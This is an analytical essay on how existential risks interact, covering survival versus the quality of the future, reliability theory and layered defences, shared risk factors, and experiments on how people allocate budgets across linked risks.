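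If a reduction lasts only one century, its timing doesn't affect the chance of surviving a fixed dangerous period. Cutting a century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, multiplies that chance by 1.025 whether it happens in the first dangerous century or the last. A growing fund should therefore wait for the last one, if it could know which one that was. So increasing returns are a reason to combine efforts, but they can favour either spending now or saving, depending on what the money could buy later.

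### Survival and the quality of what survives

So far, v has been the same for every future in which humanity survives, ignoring any differences in their quality. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, the expected value of the future is P × K (counting the value after a catastrophe as zero). Survival and quality are therefore complements, just like two risks that humanity must survive. Raising K by 10% does twice as much good if P is 80% as if P is 40%, and raising P does more good if K is higher. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is sure that survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much priority to give it.

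Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that ignores K. People who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls the rule Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the benefit of an action into two parts,

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

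where P₀ and K₀ are the values without the action and P₁ and K₁ the values with it. The first part comes from making a catastrophe less likely and the second from improving the future that follows if there is none.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%, because it would be authoritarian and leave less room for different cultures and moral views. Bostrom's rule favours the government, yet the expected value of the future would be 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it. The government would be the better option only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

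The rule is safe if almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or about equally good, because K then hardly varies. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible one over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator with permanent power might never learn what is morally valuable, or might learn it and not care.

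MacAskill and Assadi consider two other defences of the rule. One is that value has an upper limit that any flourishing civilisation would nearly reach. They reply that there seems to be no similar limit to how bad things can get, so futures could still differ enormously. If terrible futures are likely enough, survival could be bad on balance, and reducing extinction risk would then do harm. The other defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it count. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups could control different parts of space. If one group put its share to the best use and the others didn't, the future could have any fraction of its potential value.

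These are plausible objections to an exclusive focus on survival, but they don't show that improving K is easier than improving P. On Ord's estimate, P is about 83%, so eliminating all existential risk would multiply the expected value of the future by 1.2. If K is only a fifth of what it could be, improving it could multiply that value by at most five. That is more room for improvement, but nobody has good estimates of how much an additional million dollars would improve K, and people disagree more about what makes a society good than about whether extinction would be bad.

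Improvements in quality, like reductions in risk, have to last. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in of values or institutions is at least as likely this century as human extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself and check the copies against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems might also be able to hold them against much stronger attackers.

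If that is right, it also weakens Thorstad's argument. An institution that could preserve a set of values for millions of years could presumably also enforce a ban on biological weapons for that long, so the dangerous period might be short. Someone who doubts that anything done now could last that long should doubt that either the safety or the improvement would last.

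## Reliability theory: backup layers and shared causes

To end humanity, a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would have to get past quarantines and vaccines, and then reach every isolated group of survivors. The models so far combine these defences into a single survival probability for pandemics. Engineers assess backups separately, because each one is worth more when the others are less reliable. Neglecting some defences against a risk can therefore make partial progress on the others more valuable.

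### Series and parallel systems

Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems fail, starts from two simple arrangements. In a series system every component has to work, so any failure is fatal. In a parallel system one working component is enough, so the system fails only if all of them do. If two independent components work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the whole system works with probability

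p₁ × p₂ in series, or p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ in parallel.

A set of risks that humanity must survive is a series system, so the first formula multiplies the survival probabilities.

The mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by how fast the system's reliability rises as that component improves. In *Component Importance*, the engineer Marvin Rausand shows that this equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system would work with it and fail without it. If two components are in series, the first is critical only if the second works, so the first's importance is p₂, the probability that the second works. If they are in parallel, the first is critical only if the second has failed, so its importance is 1 − p₂.

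A more reliable second component therefore makes the first more important in series and less important in parallel. By the cross-effect test, safety tasks are complements in a series system and substitutes in a parallel one. *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* explains that engineers use the same terms, based on the sign of the joint reliability importance, which is 1 for two components in series and −1 for two in parallel.

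The best component to improve also differs between the two arrangements. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes three components in series with reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 96%, which give a system that works about 90.3% of the time. Making the weakest component one percentage point more reliable adds 0.95 points to the system's reliability, while doing the same for the strongest adds 0.91. If the three components were backups for one another, the extra point would help most on the strongest, because a perfect backup would make the other two unnecessary. In practice, the last percentage point is usually the most expensive, so improving the strongest backup is often a poor use of money.

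Protection against existential risk combines series and backup arrangements. Rausand considers a component in series with two that back each other up. The importance of either backup is p₁(1 − p₂), where p₁ is the reliability of the series component and p₂ is that of the other backup. Similarly, a vaccine programme is worth more if humanity is likely to survive nuclear war, and less if laboratories rarely let pathogens escape.

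Some systems work as long as a minimum number of their components work. If any two out of three are enough, two of the components are complements when the third works less than half the time, and substitutes when it works more than half the time. The earlier model with three pillars and a required total of 100 points behaved in much the same way.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe extinction as the failure of three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

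p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails, and e the chance that resilience fails after both.

The benefit of cutting one layer's failure rate from 10% to 5% depends on the other two layers.

| Failure rate of each of the other two | Risk before | Risk after | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 50% | 2.50% | 1.25% | 1.25 points |

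The same improvement to one layer removes 25 times as much risk when the other layers are bad. People working on pandemic response should therefore not be discouraged if laboratories are careless and nobody has prepared shelters.

In both rows, the improvement halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which layer's failure rate we can halve the most times, instead of comparing percentage points. For example, if a large asteroid hit the Earth, the damage would almost certainly be global, so trying to contain it would achieve little. They would rather spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food production in case one hits. An epidemic grows in many small steps, which gives people more opportunities to respond, and acting early can make a large difference.

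They conclude that a sufficiently large budget should usually support all three layers. For instance, halving a layer's failure rate for the first time might cost $1 billion for prevention, $3 billion for response and $5 billion for resilience, and each further halving in the same layer might cost twice as much as the last. With $3 billion, the best plan is to halve prevention's failure rate twice. With $15 billion, a planner could halve it four times, but would do better to halve it three times and halve each of the other two rates once. That makes five halvings instead of four, which reduces the risk to a thirty-second of its original level instead of a sixteenth.

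This advice depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every dollar removes the same number of percentage points from the failure rate of whichever layer receives it. If all three layers fail half the time and the budget can remove 45 points in total, dividing it equally leaves a risk of 4.3%, while spending it all on one layer leaves 1.25%. Under the same assumption, Elga and colleagues found that a planner facing several separate risks should even out the ratios of survival probability to addressability as far as the budget allows. The results differ because, for a given total, a product is largest when its factors are equal. This favours evenness when the goal is to maximise a product of survival probabilities, but with backup layers the goal is to minimise a product of failure rates, which is a reason to concentrate spending.

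Halving any layer's failure rate reduces the risk of extinction equally, but only halving prevention's failure rate also halves the number of lesser catastrophes. If each layer fails 10% of the time, halving prevention's failure rate reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, while halving resilience's failure rate leaves it at 1%. Anyone who also cares about disasters that humanity would survive therefore has a reason to favour prevention.

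Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that their formula could cover several risks, though they do not work out how to divide money between them. Suppose each of the three layers of defence against pandemics fails half the time, which makes the pandemic risk 12.5%, and nuclear war is an independent 10% risk. Halving the failure rate of pandemic prevention would add 5.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. The same improvement would add 6.25 points if somebody had already removed the nuclear risk, but only 2.8 if they had instead halved the failure rate of pandemic response. People working on pandemic prevention should therefore give much more attention to the other defences against pandemics than to nuclear war.

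### Defences that fail together

The formula for three layers still holds if their failures are related, because g and e already take the earlier failures into account. The danger is using the wrong values for g and e. For example, a health service that contains 90% of ordinary outbreaks may do much worse against a pathogen that a skilled terrorist chose because it is hard to contain.

A single event can also disable every layer. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time, and one of those ten percentage points comes from a war that knocks out all three. Even if their other failures are independent, all three fail together about 1.07% of the time, more than ten times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying their failure rates. Halving one layer's other failures would reduce this risk by less than 0.04 percentage points, while halving the chance of the war would reduce it by 0.5 points.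 Rausand therefore warns that Birnbaum's measure, in its basic form, cannot be used when components share a cause of failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing an AI catastrophe and recovering from one. If essential institutions also rely on the same AI models, they may all fail at once. These are reasons to check whether supposed backups are separate. The paper does not estimate how often such failures would happen.

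### Risks that would happen in the same future

When failures overlap, a set of backups is less safe than their individual failure rates suggest. Overlap between fatal risks instead lowers the total risk, because humanity can lose its future only once. The next table shows this for two risks of 20% each.

| How often the two coincide | Total risk | Removed by eliminating one | Removed by eliminating both |
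|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 20 points | 40 points |
| As often as if independent (4%) | 36% | 16 points | 36 points |
| In half the cases (10%) | 30% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Always (20%) | 20% | None | 20 points |

Eliminating one risk lowers the total probability of catastrophe by that risk's probability minus the probability that both catastrophes would have happened. This joint probability is also the cross-effect, so the more two risks overlap, the more strongly they are complements. Two people who agree that each risk is 20% can therefore disagree about whether eliminating one lowers the total by 20 percentage points or not at all.

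Independence is usually just a convenient assumption. If incompetent governments are a major reason for both AI risk and nuclear risk, then a world that would have had an AI catastrophe is also more likely than average to have a nuclear war. Preventing the AI catastrophe therefore does less good than it would if the risks were independent, much as curing heart disease does less good for a smoker, who still has an unusually high risk of lung cancer.

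### Catastrophes that are fatal only together

Humanity might survive a nuclear war or a pandemic, but not both in quick succession. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* defines this kind of danger as an existential risk arising from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be an existential risk by itself. Many animals are endangered by a similar combination of threats. The black-footed ferret, for instance, lost much of its habitat, while hunting and plague reduced the prairie dogs it eats.

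Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller human example, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Two planes collided there. The attack contributed to the disaster by removing a safeguard at the second airport.

As a rough calculation, suppose that nuclear war and a severe pandemic each have an independent 10% chance of happening this century, and that extinction follows only if whichever comes second strikes before humanity has recovered from the first. The chance that both happen is 1%. If they come at random times and recovery takes 20 years, the chance of extinction is about 0.36%. Preventing either catastrophe would remove all of that risk, so preventing the other as well would not reduce it further. Halving the recovery time would reduce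 the risk to 0.19%. These figures would be higher if a nuclear war also made pandemics more likely, for example by destroying hospitals and sewers.

When two catastrophes would be fatal only in combination, partial progress has the highest possible value, because removing one danger is enough. When either would be fatal alone and the two always coincide, removing one achieves nothing. So to decide whether to work on one of two disasters that tend to come together, we also need to know whether humanity could survive the other.

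Real catastrophes probably pose some extinction risk alone and some in combination. If each event in the example also had a 1% chance of causing extinction by itself, preventing nuclear war would remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk from the war alone, in addition to the 0.36 points from the combination. Work on nuclear war could therefore be several times as valuable as its direct extinction risk suggests, but only if the combination is as deadly as the example assumes.

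### Working on shared causes

A shared cause doesn't have to be able to cause extinction itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors and give the example of regional wars, which can damage the international cooperation that many defences depend on.

There can be a strong arithmetical case for working on shared causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that AI and engineered pandemics each have a 60% chance of destroying humanity if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each is then a 20% risk overall, but their combined risk is 32%, rather than the 36% it would be if they were independent.

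Eliminating the danger from AI would remove 12 points of this risk, while preventing the war would remove 13, even though the war itself kills nobody in the example. If a third risk depended on the war in the same way, preventing the war would remove 13.3 points, while eliminating any one of the three risks would remove only 8.4. A shared cause becomes more important relative to any one risk as more risks depend on it.

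*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues for work of this kind. The response to almost any catastrophe depends on how well governments, scientists and the public can combine what they know and act on it. The paper compares humanity to a tightrope walker, who gains more from a balancing pole than from trying to stop every gust of wind. A society that makes better decisions should also be better prepared for dangers nobody has thought of yet, while work on a single known risk may not help with those.

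They support this with experiments in which small groups performed tasks such as brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. In another experiment, a prediction market, where people bet on future events, forecast disease rates better than projections from past trends. These results make it plausible that institutions could learn to make better decisions. But unlike governments, small groups of volunteers don't command armies or have to satisfy voters, and a government may know what would reduce a risk and still refuse to do it.

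*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, makes the related argument that work on lesser catastrophes complements work on existential ones. It is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone, but a civilisation that avoids these disasters would have more resources and better institutions for dealing with any threat that could.

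The main objection is that broad work may change each risk too little. In the example with war and two risks, suppose a programme to make AI safer could halve the danger from AI, whether or not there is a war. It would remove 6 points of total risk. A peace programme with the same budget would have to reduce the chance of a great-power war from 20% to about 11% to do as well. It seems unlikely that the money would usually achieve this, because such a war depends on the decisions of several governments and on rivalries that may be decades old. A specific measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, needs to change much less.

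If three risks depend on the war, the peace programme only needs to reduce the war's probability to about 14%. The choice therefore depends on how many risks share the cause, how strongly it affects each of them, and how much a budget can change it. There is very little evidence on the last point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question whether extra effort does more good against specific risks, groups of similar risks, or the factors behind them.

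A broad measure can also reduce some risks while increasing others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that closer international coordination may make countries more dependent on one another, so that a failure in one spreads more easily. *No Place to Hide?* studies which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe. It finds that isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help against many of them, but that several of these factors conflict. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation.

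War does so much harm that preventing it is worthwhile even if war turns out to have little to do with extinction. That harm is a good reason to support work on preventing war, but not a reason to consider that work the best way to reduce existential risk.

### A network of fifty risks

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015) attempts to measure how risks affect each other. It uses a World Economic Forum survey, published in 2013, in which over 1,000 experts rated how likely each of 50 global risks was to materialise within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert also named up to ten pairs of risks that influenced one another. These pairs formed a network with 515 links, or about 20 for each risk.

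Szymanski and colleagues then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which of the 50 risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. In their model, an inactive risk can start by itself or be set off by an active risk linked to it, and an active risk can end. They compare this to house fires in a city, where some start by themselves and others spread from next door. They fitted three numbers to the historical record to determine how strongly the experts' ratings affect each kind of change.

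The recorded history is about 90 times as probable under the model with links between risks as under one in which risks could only start by themselves, and the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. In simulations, about 14 risks were active at a time with the links and about 11 without them. Severe income disparity set off the most other risks, followed by chronic government deficits and rising greenhouse gas emissions. Cyber attacks were likely to start but set off few other risks.

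This is some evidence that global problems tend to cluster, but it doesn't show that one causes another. A recession could raise unemployment, deficits and political conflict in the same months, and a model that only allows problems to start on their own or by contagion would count some of those increases as contagion. The improvement is also small for a record of 7,800 monthly observations, which the researchers coded themselves from published reports.

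The ranking of contagious risks deserves even less confidence. Every link runs in both directions, so the network doesn't show which risk causes which. The model also calculates each link's strength from the experts' likelihood rating of the risk at the receiving end, and it assumes that risks rated more likely last longer and so have more time to set off others. As a result, the five most contagious risks match the five that the experts considered most likely, except in fifth place. Income disparity may be at the top mainly because the experts thought it was very likely.

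The study provides even weaker evidence about extinction. The model records only whether a risk is active, so a local water shortage and a global one can count the same. The experts judged risks over a ten-year period, and none of the events used to fit the model came close to ending humanity. The list of risks includes the spread of weapons of mass destruction and vulnerability to pandemics, but has no separate entry for nuclear war or advanced AI. Szymanski and colleagues found that small random changes to the ratings made little difference to their results, but that check would not reveal a mistake that most of the experts shared.

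## Experiments: how people divide effort among linked risks

Few people who decide how much to spend on different risks will first solve an optimisation problem. Elga and colleagues tested how well people divide a budget without doing so. They asked participants to imagine directing an organisation that works on existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much that probability would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their goal was to minimise the probability that any of the three would happen.

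The team recruited about 3,600 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who finished and passed a comprehension check. Each participant worked through six of 120 problems for a flat fee of $3, with no bonus for better answers.

### Spreading the money too evenly

Participants divided the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks ranges from 0 (one risk gets everything) to about 1.10 (each gets a third). The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, equal to that of a split such as 62%, 32% and 6%. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, equal to that of a split such as 50%, 30% and 20%.

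This reported bias is in the mean allocations, and averaging can exaggerate it. If half the participants put all their effort into reducing one risk and the other half put all of theirs into reducing another, the mean is an even split, although nobody chose one.

A better clue to what people were doing comes from a simple rule that Elga and colleagues fitted to the answers. It gives each risk a score,

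wᵢ = −βₛ × sᵢ/(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + βₐ × aᵢ/(a₁ + a₂ + a₃),

where s is the survival probability and a the addressability. Each risk then receives a share of the budget proportional to e^w. A larger βₛ means that people give more to risks that humanity is unlikely to survive, and a larger βₐ means that they give more to risks that money can reduce.

| | Weight on survival probability (βₛ) | Weight on addressability (βₐ) |
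|---|---|---|
| Best allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Participants told how far money lowers each risk (783 people) | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Participants told how far money raises each survival probability (797) | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| The same, with a multiplying factor (492) | 0.40 | 3.31 |

People in the first group gave addressability about 80% of the weight it needed, but they gave survival probability only about a quarter of the weight it needed. Averaging over people who disagree would shrink both weights, but it wouldn't obviously shrink one so much more than the other.

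These mistakes often lower the chance of survival only slightly. In the earlier example with risks A, B and C, the first group's rule would put 45% of the budget on A, 43% on B and 12% on C. Humanity would then have an 18.8% chance of surviving all three, compared with 20.3% under the best division and 9.5% with no spending. The rule does worse at choosing which risk should get the most money. For the pair of risks with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%, it would give the more dangerous one only about 26% of the budget instead of 60%, though this figure is rough because the rule was fitted to three risks. Even then, the overall chance of survival would be 3.7% instead of 3.9%.

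The other two groups were included to test whether a clearer presentation would help. The multiplying factor is how many times larger the chance of avoiding a disaster would become if the whole budget went to that disaster. Going from 30% to 60%, for instance, is a factor of 2. The factor equals 1 plus a/s, so ranking the disasters by it gives the right order of priority. But 59% of the people who saw it failed the comprehension check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Those who passed did no better.

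Elga and colleagues report no significant difference between the three presentations, but their t-tests could not have found one. The three shares always add up to the whole budget, so the average difference between any two groups is zero however people divide it. A more informative measure is the correlation between people's allocations and the best ones, which was 0.74 in the first group and 0.52 in each of the others. The new presentations may therefore have made people's allocations slightly worse.

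Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to work out how the separate projects combine. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

### The worst-first heuristic

In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) found what looks like the opposite mistake. They studied what they call conjunctive risk, where success requires several uncertain events to go well. Suppose you win a prize only if two independent requirements are met, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 40% chance. You can raise the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70%. Both options give you a 14% chance of winning, so you should be indifferent.

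People tended to prefer improving the less likely requirement, the "weaker link". Lewis and colleagues had expected them to prefer the 30-point improvement because 30 is more than 15. The team ran nine experiments with 3,653 participants in total, including three reported in a supplement. These are the six main ones.

| Study | Participants | What they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | Whether to type for an improvement, with equal overall gains from either link | 59% of offers accepted for the weaker link, 49% for the stronger |
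| 2 | 248 | The same, but with a larger overall gain from the stronger link | Acceptance 5 to 9 points lower for the stronger link |
| 3 | 240 | As in Study 1, with the overall chance displayed | Acceptance about 5 points higher for the weaker link |
| 4 | 840 | Which of two equal improvements to choose, or which of the two resulting lotteries to enter | 64% favoured the weaker link when choosing improvements, 50% when choosing lotteries |
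| 5 | 229 | Which of two equally damaging cuts to accept | 59% cut the stronger link, 41% the weaker |
| 6 | 67 managers | Which part of a hypothetical car project to help | 87% helped the weaker part |

In the first three studies, participants earned an improvement by typing "ab" a set number of times. For example, typing it 45 times might raise either a 40% chance to 50% or a 20% chance to 25%, with a 75-cent bonus for a win. Each participant faced four pairs of these offers. In Studies 1 and 3, the two offers in each pair were mathematically equivalent.

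Lewis and colleagues think people judge an improvement mainly by its effect on the biggest obstacle, which they call the worst-first heuristic. In a supplementary experiment, participants judged that improving the weaker link raised their overall chances more than an equivalent improvement to the stronger one. Misjudgement explains only part of the behaviour, because in Study 3 people could see that the overall effect was the same and still worked harder for the weaker link. The researchers suggest that people also feel a stronger urge to deal with whatever seems worst.

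Study 4 is the most informative. Some participants chose between raising one link from 20% to 28% and raising the other from 40% to 56%. Others made the same decision as a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 28% and 40% and the other with chances of 20% and 56%. The preference for the weaker link disappeared in the second version. People seem to focus on the weakest link when they choose what to improve, and less so when they compare complete alternatives. This gives some support to showing officials complete spending plans. However, the two lotteries were equally good, so the study doesn't show that people would pick the better plan when one was better.

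In most of these studies, the preference did not lower participants' chance of winning, because both improvements were worth the same. The exception was Study 2, where the researchers added between one and four percentage points to the improvement in the stronger link, so that it offered a better chance of winning for the same amount of typing. People still accepted it less often than the improvement in the weaker link.

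That result depends heavily on which participants the researchers counted. They had aimed for 600 participants in Study 2 and kept 248 after removing those who failed comprehension questions or answered quickly. The excluded participants leaned towards the stronger link, which was the right answer in that study. Without these exclusions, Studies 2 and 3 show no significant preference for the weaker link, though the other studies do. Lewis and colleagues suggest that inattentive people choose the larger number, while attentive people realise the problem is harder than that and then rely on a different shortcut.

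The managers in Study 6 had to finish both the sensors and the navigation software for a self-driving car to earn their company a $100 million bonus. They read verbal descriptions of each team's prospects and estimated the probabilities themselves. The effect was the largest of all, but the sample was small and no real money depended on the answers.

### Paying more when success is already likely

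Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, studied a simpler decision with a single chance of success. They asked whether people would put more effort into raising a low chance or a high one by the same amount. They were confident that people would put more effort into raising the low one, but a pilot study contradicted this.

In one experiment, 158 people in a university laboratory decided whether to type "ab" repeatedly to improve their chance of winning each of 15 small prizes. For a $5 gift card, typing it 110 times would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Both increases are 12 percentage points, but across all the prizes the odds of agreeing to type were about 3.5 times as high when the chance was already good.

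Lewis and Simmons argue that people anticipate how they will feel afterwards. Money spent on extra raffle tickets feels well spent if you win, even if you would have won without them. In a separate study, 403 people rated the decision to buy extra tickets. Those who imagined winning gave it 4.6 out of 7 and those who imagined losing gave it 3.2, although the extra tickets did not change the outcome in either case.

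They express the idea as a weighted average,

willingness to invest = (1 − w) × (value of the improvement) + w × (value of the final chance).

If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, someone would pay $2.60 to raise their chance of winning from 80% to 90%, but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%. Someone who cared only about the improvement would pay $1 for either.

People may instead prefer to improve high chances of success because they dislike finding out that they wasted their effort. Lewis and Simmons tested this by promising 181 participants that they would learn whether their decision had mattered, whatever they chose. The preference became smaller but didn't go away. It also appeared in a study of 422 people that included four scenarios about preventing something bad. In one, a costly lobbying campaign would reduce the chance of a harmful regulation either from 96% to 81% or from 19%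 to 4%. Across the four scenarios, participants were more willing to act when the harm was already unlikely.

This may help explain why partial progress on existential risk can seem pointless. If other risks are large, removing one adds fewer percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, which is a good reason to value the work less. But someone who expects humanity to fail anyway may also undervalue each point that remains. A researcher who thinks the world is probably doomed should be suspicious of the feeling that a five-point improvement is hardly worth the effort.

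The size of the stakes could have the opposite effect. Lewis and Simmons also found that people preferred a small increase in the chance of a large reward to a large increase in the chance of a small one, even when both raised expected value by the same amount. Someone impressed by the vast potential of humanity's future might therefore overvalue a tiny reduction in risk. All the prizes in these experiments were modest, so applying either finding to catastrophic risks is speculative.

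### Too much attention to the worst risk, or too little?

Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers may neglect less severe threats that would be easier to reduce, while Elga and colleagues warn that people spend too little on the threats humanity is least likely to survive. A funder who took both warnings at face value would have to move money in opposite directions.

The tasks have different correct answers. In the example with chances of 20% and 40%, someone who must choose one improvement should be indifferent between the two. Someone who can divide the same budget should split it evenly, because the ratio of survival probability to addressability is 1.33 for both. The even split gives a 15.1% chance of success, compared with 14% for either improvement alone. Participants who spread their money would look sensible in this case, but those in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues could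 not spread it.

The two results still conflict after allowing for the differences in wording and format. In this example, the rule fitted to the first group in Elga's study would put about 62% of the budget on the stronger link, whereas most participants in Study 4 of Lewis and colleagues chose the weaker one. One point on the weaker link is worth two on the stronger link here. Elga's participants behaved as if it were worth less than two, and those in Study 4 as if it were worth more.

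A likely reason is the size of the gap between the possible improvements. In Study 4, people were less inclined to favour the weaker link when the improvement in the stronger one was many times larger. Elga and colleagues generated their problems at random, with addressabilities from 1% to 98%, so their participants often saw one disaster that money could reduce far more than the others. Such a gap is easy to notice and gives people a simple reason to favour that disaster. Differences in attention may also matter, since Lewis and colleagues excluded more than half of the people they had aimed to recruit in two of their studies. Giving the same people both tasks would be the obvious way to test these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

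The two habits do conflict, but they appear under different conditions, so neither study proves that people in general care too much or too little about the worst risk.

Lewis and Simmons's findings fit both. Their formula depends on the final chance of success, which was the same for both links in most of the worst-first experiments, so it predicts no preference there. In Elga's task, people may have treated each disaster as a separate project and preferred the projects that were likely to end well. That would lead them to neglect disasters with low survival probabilities, but Elga and colleagues say the reasons for their participants' choices remain unclear.

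When the risks are moderate, focusing too much on the worst one is probably a bigger mistake than ignoring the survival probabilities. Elga acknowledged in the forum discussion that ignoring them leads to only a small error when they are all above 90%. Someone who chooses an AI project because AI seems scarier, when a pandemic project would remove twice as much risk for the same money, loses almost half the possible benefit. But if the largest risk is 90%, ignoring the survival probabilities is the more serious error.

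### A repeated chance of losing everything

Participants in these experiments make a single decision, whereas humanity has to keep surviving. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment with 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". Participants who went extinct lost the bonus they had built up and could earn nothing more. In each round, participants could pay 2p to halve the risk, and another 2p to halve it again.

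The best strategy depends on how much a participant has to lose, counting both past earnings and those still to come. If this is £2, halving a 10% risk saves 10p on average, halving it again saves 5p, and halving it a third time saves 2.5p. A fourth halving would save only 1.25p, less than it costs. Similarly, the participant should halve a 5% risk twice and a 2.5% risk once. All three risks end up at 1.25%, but the participant spends three times as much on the 10% risk as on the 2.5% risk.

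Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly over the rounds, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This is closer to the result of Elga and colleagues than to the worst-first heuristic, perhaps because participants saw one risk at a time, with no worse one beside it to draw their attention.

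Because the rounds repeat, making a single round safe also achieves little by itself. If the three levels of risk were equally common, someone who never invested would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving all 100 rounds. Reducing every risk to 1.25% would raise that chance to about 28%.

People do better when they only have to decide whether to take a risk. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 participants choose 100 times between a safe lottery worth 0.5p on average and a risky one worth 5p but with a 5% chance of extinction. For some participants, extinction wiped out everything they had earned. Their choices were very close to the best strategy of taking some risks early and becoming more careful as earnings grow.

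The other participants kept what they had earned and lost only their future earnings. For them, a risky choice was worth 4.25p more than a safe one, after allowing for the 5% chance of earning nothing in that round, but it also carried a 5% chance of losing all future earnings. It therefore made sense only once those future earnings had fallen below 85p, which happened after round 56. These participants took more risks towards the end, but they started much too soon. By round 50, when they should still have been playing safe, they were choosing the risky lottery almost half the time.

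The two versions of the experiment suggest that people find it easier to protect what they already have than to value a future they have not yet reached. For existential risk, nearly all of the potential loss is in such a future. The evidence for this difference is thin, though, because it comes from one small experiment in which the future lasted ten minutes.

### When each group controls one task

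Biologists work on pandemics, arms control experts on nuclear weapons and computer scientists on AI, and no one divides a single world budget among all existential risks. This arrangement avoids some of the errors above, because nobody has to compare the risks, but it depends on each community trusting the others to do their part.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an extreme version in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low island where each citizen builds a wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so that wall determines how safe everyone is. People usually contribute too little to public goods because they can benefit from what others provide. But on the island, anyone who builds a lower wall than their neighbours floods their own land too, so Hirshleifer expected the shortfall to be smaller for this kind of protection than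 for other public goods.

But nobody wants to build higher than the lowest wall either, because the extra height would waste money. Any height can therefore persist once everyone expects it, including one that leaves the island badly protected.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested such a situation in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Each student earned

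60 cents + 20 cents × (the lowest number in the group) − 10 cents × (their own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

About a third of the students began with 7 and hardly anyone began with 1. But everyone's reward depended on the lowest choice in the group, so the students who had chosen high numbers lost money and lowered their choices in the following rounds. The lowest choice in every group was soon 1, and by the tenth round nearly three quarters of the students were choosing 1, though they all understood that everyone would be better off if they all chose 7. When the researchers made effort free, almost everyone chose 7. Pairs of students who played together repeatedly also usually reached 7, even when effort was costly.

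Group size matters because a single low choice is enough to spoil the result. Suppose that the others will each choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 rather than 1 gains you 60 cents if they all choose 7 and loses you 60 cents otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if there is a more than 50% chance that they all do. The confidence you need in each person to reach that threshold is 50% with one partner, about 71% with two, and about 95% with 14.

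Three communities working on three risks would therefore have a fairly easy problem if each acted as a unit, but each contains many organisations. A single careless laboratory can let a dangerous pathogen escape, so preventing laboratory accidents may be more like the game with 15 or 1,500 players than the game with three.

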